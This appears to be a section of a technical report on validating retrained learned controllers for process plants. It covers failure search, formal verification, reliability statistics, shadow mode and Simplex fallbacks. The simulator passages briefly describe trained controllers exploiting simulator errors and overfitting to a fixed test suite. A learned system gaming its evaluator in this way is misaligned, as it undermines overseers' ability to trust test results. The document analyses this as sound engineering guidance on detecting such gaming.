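### Searching for failures nobody thought of

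A fixed test suite contains only situations that the engineers thought of or that had already happened. Search-based testing looks for other situations by altering scenarios a little at a time and keeping the alterations that produce new or worse behaviour.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for failures in controllers trained for five simulated tasks. Three were textbook control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two involved legged robots. The controllers succeeded in 93% to 99% of 100 ordinary runs. Two hours of searching then found an average of 77 to 1,184 failures, depending on the task. These counts are not failure rates, because the search targeted situations where failures were likely, but they show that a controller that succeeds in 97% of ordinary runs can still have many undiscovered failures.

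The team then used the records of this search to train a second controller for each task, and compared the two controllers from identical starting states. This is differential testing, which needs no known correct answer because each controller serves as the standard for the other. Their average scores were close, but another two-hour search found an average of about 2,500 starting states per task from which the original controller did worse. In the task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the second controller's average score was slightly lower (−84.2 against −81.3, within the margin of error), but it beat the original from 5,450 of the starting states the search found.

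These numbers are less alarming than they look, because He and colleagues counted any difference in score, however small, and many cases were near-duplicates. On a task with an underpowered car on a hill, 3,752 cases fell into about 58 distinct regions. A plant would set a minimum difference to count, such as an extra half hour over the ammonia limit. It would also not need to train a second controller, because it already has the old version. The engineers could run the search overnight to look for storms and faults that the old version handles and the new one does not.

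Testers can add the failures they find to the suite, but failures found on one version may not test the next version well. Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 controllers for each of four simple arcade games. They searched for positions from which a strong controller soon lost, then had 20 similarly strong controllers play from the same positions. These controllers failed about 24% of the tests in Breakout, 42% and 50% in two other games, and 88% in Space Invaders. If plant controllers resemble the ones for Breakout, a suite of the old version's failures will miss much of what is wrong with the new one, so testers will have to run a new search after each retraining.

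The high figure for Space Invaders is probably due to impossible tests. At least one controller had passed each of 38% of the tests there, and the researchers suspect that many of the others had no solution. An aeration suite could easily contain such tests, for example a storm so large that ammonia would exceed the limit even with every blower at full power. Both versions would fail, so engineers would learn nothing about the update. The one scenario in the table above that both versions fail may be impossible too.

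To build a more reusable suite, Betten's group ran each candidate test on 15 controllers. They kept tests that at least one controller passed and many failed, and sorted them by the behaviour they produced to avoid near-copies. In Space Invaders, sorting raised the number of distinct situations per test from about 2 to about 31. With candidates from the same search tool, tests chosen using 15 controllers had failure rates 5 to 17 percentage points higher than those chosen using one. Engineers who retrain with several seeds already have a set of controllers for this. They would need much longer tests, because a failure in these games meant losing within ten steps, and ten steps at the aeration plant last only two and a half hours.

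### When the simulator or the suite misleads

All of these results depend on the simulator. If the engineers test the new version in the simulator that trained it, they cannot detect an error the two share. In the simplified plant model used to explain misleading records, an extra milligram of oxygen per litre lowers ammonia by three milligrams per litre. Suppose the simulator still uses that figure, but cold water has slowed the microorganisms and the true figure is now two. When a heavier load adds 1.2 milligrams of ammonia per litre, the new version raises oxygen by 0.4. In the simulator, ammonia returns exactly to its usual level, since 1.2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0, so the new version passes however many times the test is repeated. At the plant, ammonia stays 0.4 milligrams per litre too high, since 1.2 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

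Training can make such simulator errors more harmful because it favours actions that score well in the simulator, including those that do so only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated ammonia falls unrealistically fast below 10 °C, for instance, training will tend to produce a controller that reduces aeration on nights that cold.

The engineers also have to rerun the old version whenever they refit the simulator, because its 196 passes came from the old simulator. If it passes only 190 scenarios in the refitted one, the fair comparison is 190 against the new version's 197, and retraining improved the controller more than it first seemed. The refitted simulator may still be biased towards the new version, which trained in it, just as the old simulator may be biased towards the old version, so the evidence for a version is much stronger if it does better in both.

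Before relying on the refitted simulator, the engineers can hold back the latest month of records from the fitting, run the simulator on that month's loads and oxygen levels, and compare the predicted ammonia with the measurements. This would expose many errors. But the old version was controlling the oxygen that month, so they also need a step test, as for a predictive controller, to check the simulated response to oxygen.

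They can also run each scenario with the simulator set to a range of plausible plant behavior, for example with ammonia removal 20% faster or slower and delays between three and five hours. A second, independent simulator, perhaps based on the biochemistry of the process, would be better, though it could take months to build. A new version that passes only when the simulator's settings are exactly right should not control the blowers.

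The suite also becomes less informative with use. Whenever a version fails, the engineers adjust the reward, the data or the training settings and try again, so the controller can end up fitted to those 200 scenarios without anyone intending it. If a later version passes 199 of them but only 44 of 50 new ones, it has probably been overfitted.

*Alteron* stores its test set with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to the files. This keeps comparisons between versions fair, but it does not stop developers from tuning to the tests. A plant could keep the fixed suite for comparison and have someone outside the development team generate new storms and faults for each release. Both versions would run on the new scenarios once before the developers could see them. The plant's own staff might be a good choice to generate these scenarios, since a vendor has an interest in passing.

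### What a proof can establish

A test checks one set of readings or one simulated day, whereas a proof can cover every combination of readings in a range. The engineers might want to prove that when outlet ammonia is between 80% and 100% of the limit, the new version never writes an oxygen target below 1.5 for any values of the other five readings within their normal ranges. No number of tests could establish that, because there are infinitely many combinations.

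The proof is possible because many neural networks consist of simple units. In the most common design, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). When every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and its minimum over a range is easy to find. But a network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, far too many to check one at a time.

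Verification software therefore uses branch and bound. It first calculates a cautious lower bound on the target over the whole range. If the bound is 1.6, the proof is complete. If it is 1.3, the true minimum might still be above 1.5, so the software picks a unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, for which it can calculate tighter bounds. If these are 1.55 and 1.4, it has proved the first case and splits the second again. It stops when it has proved every case or found actual readings for which the target is below 1.5. Engineers can use such a counterexample as a new test.

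The result applies only to the network. A proof that the target stays at or above 1.5 does not show that 1.5 is enough oxygen. To prove that ammonia stays under its limit, the engineers would have to include a model of the plant, and an error in that model would undermine the proof just as it undermines a simulation. The proof also does not cover sensor errors. If the ammonia sensor is stuck at half the limit, the proven rule never applies, however high the actual ammonia level is.

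Proofs are still useful for an update because they can ensure that certain properties hold in every installed version, though retraining may change much else. Operators could list ten properties that every version must have, such as a minimum target near the ammonia limit or a high target when the oxygen sensor reads zero, and install a new version only if it is proved to have all ten.

### Reusing a proof after an update

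A proof about one set of weights does not automatically hold for another. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) developed IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of cases from the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the remaining tree. In a small worked example, a proof from scratch took nine bound calculations and IVAN took three.

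The networks in the full experiments had between 300 and 9,508 units. Most were image classifiers, but the smallest came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so they are the closest to a plant controller. The updates rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers to make the networks run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a proof from scratch for the image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. In the best case, it cut the proof time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds.

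Its advantage shrank as the weights changed more. On the aircraft networks, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast after the finer 16-bit rounding, but only 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight in five image classifiers at random:

| Size of the random changes | Speed of IVAN relative to a fresh proof | Networks on which IVAN was faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 | 5 of 5 |
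| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 | 4 of 5 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 | 1 of 5 |

With changes of 10%, reusing the old proof was usually slower than starting again, because the saved splits no longer suited the network.

A later tool, Olive, reuses the saved tree but first examines the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, tested it on 1,445 problems with image classifiers of 512 to 6,756 units. Olive was on average 1.7 to 36 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, depending on the network and the update, while IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. Nearly all of Olive's advantage over IVAN came from networks that lacked the desired property, so it would mainly be useful for rejecting a bad version quickly. The updates were also mild, since Zhang and colleagues only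 rounded weights or set a small share of them to zero, and did not round the larger networks because that could have changed their behaviour too much.

Full retraining from a new random seed is a much bigger change than any of these, because it replaces every weight and may give the units different roles. The old proof may have split on unit 17 because that unit responded to cold water. If unit 17 in the new network responds to the time of day instead, the saved split is useless. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as a method for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Adding a seventh reading to the aeration controller would violate the first condition, and retraining it from scratch would probably violate the second.

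Engineers could preserve more of the proof by restricting how they retrain. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes proving the property for an interval around each weight, so that the proof already covers any update within the intervals. The intervals have to be narrow enough for the proof to succeed, which may severely limit what the network can learn. Engineers could also retrain only the last layer and reuse the calculations for all the earlier layers. Starting from the old weights might keep the networks similar enough for IVAN, but training only on the newest year of data adds to the risk that the new network forgets how to handle storms.

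Such restrictions may not be worthwhile for the aeration controller. With six inputs and two layers of 64 units, its network would be less than half the size of the aircraft networks. In the 16-bit experiment on those networks, the harder proofs took 305 seconds in total from scratch and 32 seconds with IVAN. Saving four and a half minutes makes little difference at a plant that retrains once a quarter. Full retraining may well prevent engineers from reusing an old proof, but for a small controller they probably have time to run a new one.

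Work from one proof can also be reused for other questions about the same version. To find how large an error in the ammonia reading the new controller can tolerate before its target falls below 1.5, engineers could try a wide range of errors, then narrower ones until the proof succeeds. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of on and off units already ruled out for a wider range and skip them when checking a narrower one. This made such series of proofs up to 1.9 times as fast. The saved combinations cannot be reused after the weights are retrained.

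A different kind of proof compares the two versions directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that can prove two networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount for every input in a range. It tracks the difference through the networks layer by layer, which is more precise than bounding each network's outputs separately and then subtracting the bounds. Its median speed-up was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. The paper lists retraining as one use, but tools of this kind work best when the two networks have similar weights.

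Retraining is meant to change a controller's behavior somewhere, so it makes more sense to prove that the new version matches the old one only in a chosen region. For example, engineers could require the two versions' targets to differ by less than 0.1 during storms, where the old version did well, and leave the new version free on dry days. Even within that region, the proof covers only single decisions in which both versions receive the same readings. Over a long storm, a target that is 0.09 lower at every step could still let ammonia build up until the two versions are receiving different readings.

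## How much of the old version's operating record counts for the new one?

By the time engineers retrain a controller, the old version has usually run the plant for months or years. That record comes from the real process, so it is free of the simulator errors that can undermine tests, but it describes a different version. A clean record can hardly show more about the new version than about the old one, so this section starts with how much it shows about the old version.

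### The 3/T limit

Suppose a version fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the luckier a clean run would have to be. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3/T

The trial on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, and operators never took over. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/840, or about 0.0036 failures per hour, which is one every 280 hours (about 12 days). A controller that needed a takeover that often on average would still have had a 5% chance of completing the trial without one.

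Showing that a controller fails less than once a year takes about 26,000 hours, or three years, of failure-free operation. A controller retrained every year never accumulates that much on one version. Its engineers can show only that it fails fewer than three times a year, or fewer than twelve if they retrain it every quarter. A single failure during that time raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which increases the required operating time from three years to nearly five.

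*What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, gives a similar rule of thumb from the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next n hours is about 50%. This follows if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, because the chance of surviving another t hours is then n/(n + t).

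The limit is valid only if the failure rate is constant, future conditions resemble past ones, and someone defines a failure in advance and notices every one. The Yokkaichi record would not have been free of failures under a definition that included the operators' requests to stop the AI.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a trial that ran from mid-January to late February. A controller that never fails while the cooling water is cold but fails every week in July would pass the winter trial every time, and another 840 winter hours would not reveal the problem. To show that the failure rate is below one a year in every season, engineers would need 26,000 hours in each. A season provides about 2,190 hours a year, so this would take 12 years. *CUBICS* (2026), a reliability model for learned components in autonomous systems, keeps a separate failure probability for each operating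 situation, which at least makes such gaps in the evidence visible.

A long clean record can also be misleading if conditions stayed easy throughout. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much confidence a clean record justifies in the worst case if successive results may depend on each other. Confidence rose at first as clean results accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero, because even an unreliable system can produce a clean record during a long stretch of easy conditions.

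### Should the count restart at zero?

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao say that the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability. But Salako and Muhammad limit their basic results to the period between significant updates, and give further training as an example of such an update.

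Restarting the count at zero discards a lot of useful evidence. After retraining, the aeration plant still has the same valves, limits and operators, and a year of operation has tested all of them. Restarting can also be too generous to the new version. If the old version failed and engineers retrained it to fix the fault, a new count leaves out the failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) repeats an older finding that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

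Their example counts demands, the occasions on which a system has to act. Suppose engineers want a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands correctly, and start by assuming that every failure probability is equally likely. They need to see 4,602 demands with no failures, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. If they ignored that failure, they would do only about half the testing needed. Engineers should therefore hesitate to ignore the old version's failures, even if they don't count its failure-free hours toward the new one.

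### A model of replacement

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much credit a new system can take from an old one that it probably improves on. They had safety software in mind, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Each system has an unknown probability of failing on a demand, p_old or p_new, and the assessor states two beliefs:

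P(p_old ≤ p_A) = 1 − α

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

The first is a belief about the old system, for example 99% confidence (α = 0.01) that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000 (p_A = 0.001). The second is the confidence that the new system is no worse.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior that gives the probability of every possible pair of p_old and p_new before testing, and few engineers could justify one in such detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs they can defend. It uses the test results to update every prior that fits those beliefs, then takes the most pessimistic answer.

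Before the new system has handled any demands, the worst-case expected value of p_new is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A)

as long as c is larger than α. With p_A = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is 0.111, over a hundred times the old system's limit. Nearly all of it comes from doubt, because the worst prior turns the 10% doubt about the improvement and the 1% doubt about the old system into a system that always fails. Ten clean demands make that very unlikely and reduce the figure to 0.0051. After 1,000 it is 0.00104. No amount of further testing will bring it below 0.001, because the stated beliefs never rule out that the old system was exactly that good and the new one is no better.

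The same formulas can be applied to the invented aeration plant. Let each day be one demand, and let a failure be a day on which operators have to take over. If the old version ran for a year without a takeover, the 95% limit is 3/365, or 0.82% a day. Treating this limit as a 95% belief (α = 0.05) gives the following worst-case chances of a takeover on any one day:

| Clean days completed by the new version | 90% confident it is no worse | 50% confident it is no worse |
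|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 55% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 365 | 0.84% | 0.91% |

The old record helps most in the first month. Thirty clean days alone would give a 95% limit of about 10% a day. The comparison is rough, because an expected value and a 95% limit are different measures. After a year the old record adds nothing, because the new version's own clean year supports the same 0.82% limit.

The confidence c is the weak point, because Littlewood's group chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no real case in which anyone had quantified it. For a bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Before testing, even 0.5 may be too high for a retrained controller. In the invented test suite, only one of five retrained versions beat the old one. A plant that has retrained many times could estimate c by counting how often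 the new version was no worse, which is another reason to keep records of rejected versions.

If the assessor doubts that the new system is at least as good as the old one, using the old record can require more failure-free demands than ignoring it. In another example, Littlewood and colleagues assume a full probability distribution for the old system, with an average of about one failure in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 failure-free demands and with c = 0.9, a 10% doubt, the new system's worst-case expected probability of failure per demand is 0.000114. A standard formula that ignores the old system supports that figure, with 99% confidence, after about 40,400 demands. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, the worst case falls to 0.0000263, which the standard formula would support only after 175,000. Here too, the comparison is approximate because the two methods measure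 slightly different things.

Using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the engineer is certain that the new system is no worse. In the same example, this prior gives 0.9/(900.9 + n) after n clean demands, or about 0.0000089 after 100,000, which is a third of the worst-case figure. The prior is optimistic because where the old system was poor, a new one that is no worse may still be mediocre. Clean tests would quickly rule out a poor system, but they take much longer to rule out a mediocre one.

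### When the old version was very good

Salako, Strigini and Zhao later applied the method to a different measure, the confidence that a system meets a required limit. In one of their examples, the makers of a self-driving car have to show, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. If they are already 90% confident that it meets a much stricter goal, they need 75.5 million clean miles when the car is assessed alone. A clean record from before a change can reduce the number of miles needed afterwards, sometimes to zero. But beyond a certain length, a longer old record increases that number again, without limit.

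This happens because the stated beliefs allow for the odd possibility that the new system falls just short of adequate if the old one is extremely good. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, since experience would not usually support it. It is less strange for a retrained network, because if the old version was an unusually lucky result of its random seed, a fresh training run will probably produce something more ordinary.

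Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger belief. However good the old system was, the new one is at least as good with probability φ. As the old system's clean record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new one approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

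where p is the required limit, ε is a stricter goal that the assessor already has some confidence both systems meet, and n is the number of clean demands the new system has handled. When n is 0, this equals φ. If engineers are only 90% confident in an update, a century of perfect operation by the old version can't make them more than 90% confident in the new one on its first day.

The old version's record can still save time later. Suppose the aeration plant requires at most one takeover a year and the stricter goal is one in ten years. With φ = 0.9 and an infinitely long clean record from the old version, the new version reaches 95% confidence after 303 clean days instead of three years.

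When engineers add an independent safety monitor, it is natural to believe that the new system is at least as safe as the old one, because it should fail only where the old one did. It is doubtful that this belief is justified for a retrained controller. Retraining can introduce failures in situations the old version handled, so engineers cannot use the same argument. An update that keeps the old weights and adds a limit outside the model is closer to the safety monitor case.

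### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Besides failures, a plant's logs record the readings, the target the old version set and what happened next, at 15-minute intervals. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how well a new policy would perform without running it.

The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to days on which the old version happened to act as the new one would. For a day of 96 decisions, the weight is

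w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a₉₆|s₉₆) / π_old(a₉₆|s₉₆)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. Engineers multiply each day's total reward by its weight and average the results. The estimate is right on average, provided that the old version sometimes took every action the new one might take.

An estimate that is right on average is of little use if it varies too much. Unequal weights make the logs less informative. A common approximation of the effective number of days divides the number of logged days by the average squared weight. Suppose the old version chooses between oxygen targets of 1.2 and 1.5 by tossing a fair coin, and the new one chooses 1.2 with probability q. With 96 choices a day, the average squared weight is [2q² + 2(1 − q)²]⁹⁶.

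| How often the new version chooses 1.2 | Average squared weight | What 365 logged days are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 365 days |
| 55% | 2.6 | 140 days |
| 60% | 43 | 8 days |
| 70% | 1.5 million | far less than one day |

A modest difference at each step compounds over a day's 96 decisions, so a few days with very large weights dominate the average. Splitting the logs into four-hour windows of 16 decisions helps a great deal. At 70%, the average squared weight falls to about 11. But with windows this short, the estimate would miss much of the slow ammonia response.

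Real plant logs are less useful than this example suggests, because controllers do not choose at random. A frozen network writes the same target every time it receives the same readings. Suppose software makes the old version deviate at random on 1% of its decisions, and the new version differs from it on one decision a day. A logged day is usable only if the old version deviated on that decision, to exactly the target the new version would write, and did not deviate on the other 95 decisions that day. Even if every deviation goes to the right target, the chance that a day is usable is 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁵, or about 0.4%, which gives 1.4 usable days a year. If the versions differ on two decisions a day, the plant will collect one usable day in about 70 years.

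Without random variation, no days are usable unless the versions agree on everything. Operators sometimes override the controller, which adds variety, but the formula requires the probability of an override, which nobody knows.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

Because a single estimate can be so unreliable, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh calculate a lower bound on the new policy's average performance in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) uses this bound to decide whether to release an update. The user chooses a minimum performance, which could be that of the old policy, and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logs to find one promising new policy and the rest to test it. It returns the policy only if the lower bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

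As with simulated scenarios, the data used to choose a policy cannot also test it fairly. Testing two policies on the same data, each with an error probability of 5%, could raise the chance of approving a bad one to 10%. Repeated retraining raises the same problem. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the error bound for k successive rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the error probability for each round. With δ at 5% and quarterly retraining, the bound reaches 100% after five years and no longer gives any assurance. To keep the total at 5% over those 20 updates, the plant would have to set δ to 0.25%, and each update would need much more data to pass.

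Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the bound. The safest makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. In a simulation with 100,000 repetitions it never erred, although it was set to allow errors 5% of the time. A plant using it would reject many good updates. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method, give tighter bounds but can err more often than the chosen rate. All three assume that the process does not change, so logs recorded before a new blower was installed can't support a guarantee about operation afterwards. The experiments covered two small textbook problems and digital marketing, where a company can randomly vary its advertisements far more easily than a plant can vary its oxygen levels.

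The bound also applies to average reward, so a new version that causes one serious ammonia breach a year could still pass if it saves enough energy to raise the average. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better for checking whether an update saves power than whether it is safe.

For logs that importance sampling cannot use well, *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) suggests fitting many models of the process to resampled versions of the logs, running the new policy in each model, and using the spread of the results to set the bound. This needs less overlap between the old and new policies than importance sampling does, but resampling does not remove any misleading patterns that the old controller created in the logs.

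A plant could make its future logs more useful by letting the current version vary its targets slightly at random and recording the probability of each choice. If it did this 5% of the time, like Google's cooling controller, and the old and new aeration versions disagreed on one decision in a four-hour window, at best about 1 window in 43 would match what the new version would have done. A situation that arises once a day would then provide about eight examples a year. That is too few to approve a new version, but the random changes would help engineers refit the simulator.

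## Which updates should go back through shadow and advisory operation?

Some of the evidence for an update has to come from the live plant, because offline tests rely on a simulator and the old version's record is for a different controller. Most updates probably need less live evidence than the first rollout did. A week or two in shadow mode and a limited closed-loop trial should be enough for many, while a few should go back to the beginning of the rollout process. A plant could also make a reasonable case for sending every update back to the beginning, or none.

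### Starting again after every update

A plant that would not let an untested controller run its blowers has no obvious reason to let a retrained one do so, since nobody has seen the new weights control anything. Bradley, in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, a trade article written partly with AI, calls a model with changed weights "functionally a new model", even if its version number stays the same. The experiments on retraining support this, because identical training runs can produce networks that score equally well but fail differently. The first rollout at Yokkaichi supports it too. Advisory operation there exposed faults that earlier checks had missed, and a plant that skips this stage after retraining might miss such faults.

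However, an update leaves much of what a first rollout tests unchanged. At the invented aeration plant, operators already know how to override the controller, and the limits and the fallback have worked for a year. According to Bradley, focused tests against the original acceptance criteria are typically enough if the new training data resemble the old, and full revalidation is for data that change the conditions the model has to work in.

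Advisory operation is also burdensome, because neither version has closed-loop authority during this stage. The aeration controller makes 96 decisions a day, so operators would have to review about 17,500 in a six-month stage. If the plant retrained every quarter, each version would be out of date before it finished the stage.

Shadow mode is much cheaper, but it cannot show what the new version does to the process.

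### What shadow mode shows about an update

Let x(k) be the number of degrees by which a tank's temperature is above its target at step k, and u(k) the controller's correction to the heating. Suppose the temperature follows

x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + u(k)

The old controller uses u(k) = −0.15x(k), which gives x(k+1) = 0.8x(k), so any deviation shrinks by 20% at each step. Retraining introduces an error that changes the control law to u(k) = −0.15x(k) + 2.

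In shadow mode, the old controller holds the temperature near its target, and the new controller's correction is always 2 higher. With the new controller in charge, the equation becomes

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + 2

The temperature starts at the target and is 2 degrees above it after one step, 3.6 after two and 4.9 after three. It eventually settles 10 degrees too high, because 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. This error is five times the difference in the shadow log, because each step adds 2 degrees before the effect of earlier steps has died away.

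An engineer who knows the process could predict this by calculating 2/(1 − 0.8). But the 0.8 depends partly on how strongly the new controller reacts to deviations, and shadow mode hardly tests that while the old controller keeps deviations small. Suppose the temperature stays within 0.2 degrees of the target during the shadow period:

| New controller | Difference from the old one in shadow mode | Result in control |
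|---|---|---|
| u = −0.15x + 2 | 2 | Settles 10 degrees too high |
| u = −0.05x + 2 | 1.98 to 2.02 | Settles 20 degrees too high |
| u = 0.1x | at most 0.05 | Unstable: each deviation grows by 5% per step |

The last controller performs by far the worst, although it looks best in the log. A large difference can also be fairly harmless. If the new controller's error alternated between +2 and −2, the average size of the difference would still be 2, but the temperature would move only about 1.1 degrees either way. Engineers should therefore record the size, direction and duration of each difference.

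For an update, engineers can do much of this comparison in seconds by replaying old records. Shadow mode can also show whether the new software works in the live installation: whether it receives the right signals in the right units and on time, copes with a missing reading, and runs for days without crashing. These checks matter most when engineers have changed a data mapping or the runtime software. Shadow mode also tests the controller under conditions more recent than its training data.

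### Treating the update as routine

One argument for installing updates under ordinary maintenance procedures is that the plant never relied on the controller's weights for safety. The limits, interlocks and oxygen loop work the same way whichever version of the controller sets the target. Google retrained its cooling controllers daily under such safeguards, and engineers routinely replace the models in predictive controllers without an advisory period.

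Delay also has a drawback, because a model that has drifted keeps running the plant while its replacement waits. Fear of changes can even prevent improvements. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) recounts an anecdote about a plant whose researchers had raised yield and quality on a pilot unit with new setpoints and a slightly different processing sequence. The plant never adopted the improvements because its last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to try again.

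The protective layer is not a sufficient safeguard, because a bad version can do harm well within its limits. Suppose software outside the temperature controller restricts u to between −1 and 1. This slows the temperature rise, but the faulty version still settles 10 degrees too high, because by then its correction is only −0.15 × 10 + 2 = 0.5.

The cost of delay depends on how far the old version has drifted. Suppose it uses 60 kilowatt-hours a day more than the retrained aeration controller would, at $0.15 each. Waiting four weeks then costs $252. If an ammonia breach costs the plant $5,000, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of one by more than about 5 percentage points. The calculation changes if the old version is already causing breaches, but the plant can return to its fixed oxygen target while it checks the retrained version.

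### Simplex: upgrades under a trusted fallback

Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that plants could safely replace control software while it was running, even if the new software contained errors.

They wanted to avoid what they call the "upgrade paradox". Critical systems often run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

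Simplex instead combines a complex controller, which may be faulty, with a simple one that engineers trust. Software monitors the plant's state and gives control to the trusted controller if the complex one breaks the rules for safe operation. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) developed the idea further. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In slides on Sha's paper with the same title, Foo attributes the system's reliability to the simple core, which maintains the critical functions when the complex software fails, rather than to having many different versions of the software.

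The team demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a plasma process that deposits material on semiconductors.

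Even Simplex includes a brief shadow stage. The new software receives live data and computes outputs, which the system monitors but does not use until they have settled. The wait mainly prevents a jolt at the switch. A controller like the faulty temperature controller would pass this stage, because its output settles at 2.

Simplex does not automatically protect product quality. Sha and colleagues distinguish safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications, such as response time and steady-state error. The 10-degree offset is a steady-state error. If damage begins at 15 degrees off target and the trusted controller takes over at 12, the faulty version never triggers the switch. But if the product is good only within 3 degrees of the target, the plant makes bad product until somebody notices the offset.

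Engineers can also make the switching rules respond to poor performance, but they need a measurement that reveals the problem soon enough. In a Simplex system with three computers, the other two can replace a failing controller within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. Two sampling periods would be half an hour at the aeration plant, but a shortage of air takes much longer to show up in the ammonia measurements. Poor control of a pendulum is visible almost immediately, while laboratory results on a product may not arrive until the next morning. Valve wear and wasted energy are also easy to miss.

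Switching to the fallback usually reduces performance too. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the typical fallback as "highly reliable, but lower performance". Switching also depends on sensors that show the true state of the plant, and on a fallback that still suits the equipment. The old learned version is not a trusted fallback in this sense, because engineers cannot easily predict its failures either. The aeration plant's fixed oxygen target is closer to what the paper describes.

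### Matching the scrutiny to the change

A third approach is to match the response to the size and kind of change. Bradley recommends three levels: a written record for minor changes, focused tests for moderate ones, and full or partial revalidation for major ones. The level depends on how much the model's behaviour has changed relative to the original acceptance criteria, because a large retraining can barely change the outputs and a small configuration change can alter them considerably. Engineers can then focus on the riskier updates and know beforehand what each update will require.

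But an update can be unsafe even when the measured change is small. The unstable temperature controller never differed from the old one by more than 0.05 in shadow mode. With the new blower at the aeration plant, a gate that compared the controller's outputs would detect no change at all. So engineers also have to check whether the plant, the inputs or the objective has changed.

The reason for retraining also matters. Bradley recommends at least a documented impact assessment whenever drift prompted the retraining, because drift suggests that conditions have moved beyond those the original validation covered. For example, the aeration controller's performance might have declined because its ammonia sensor is fouled. Retraining on a year of those readings would adapt the new version to a dirty sensor, and the controller would start making mistakes as soon as a technician cleaned the sensor.

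With these additions, matching scrutiny to the change is the best of the three approaches, as long as a new version that passes the tests gets only a limited trial, not full authority. The trial is needed because neither offline tests nor shadow mode can show how the real process responds to the new version.

### Ways to shorten the stages

*Advanced Process Control, Reinvented with AI*, from the vendor Imubit, allows one to two weeks of shadow operation, in which a first controller makes recommendations without writing setpoints. An update with unchanged inputs is unlikely to need longer. One week covers every hour of the day and every day of the week, and at one decision every 15 minutes it gives 672 decisions to compare.

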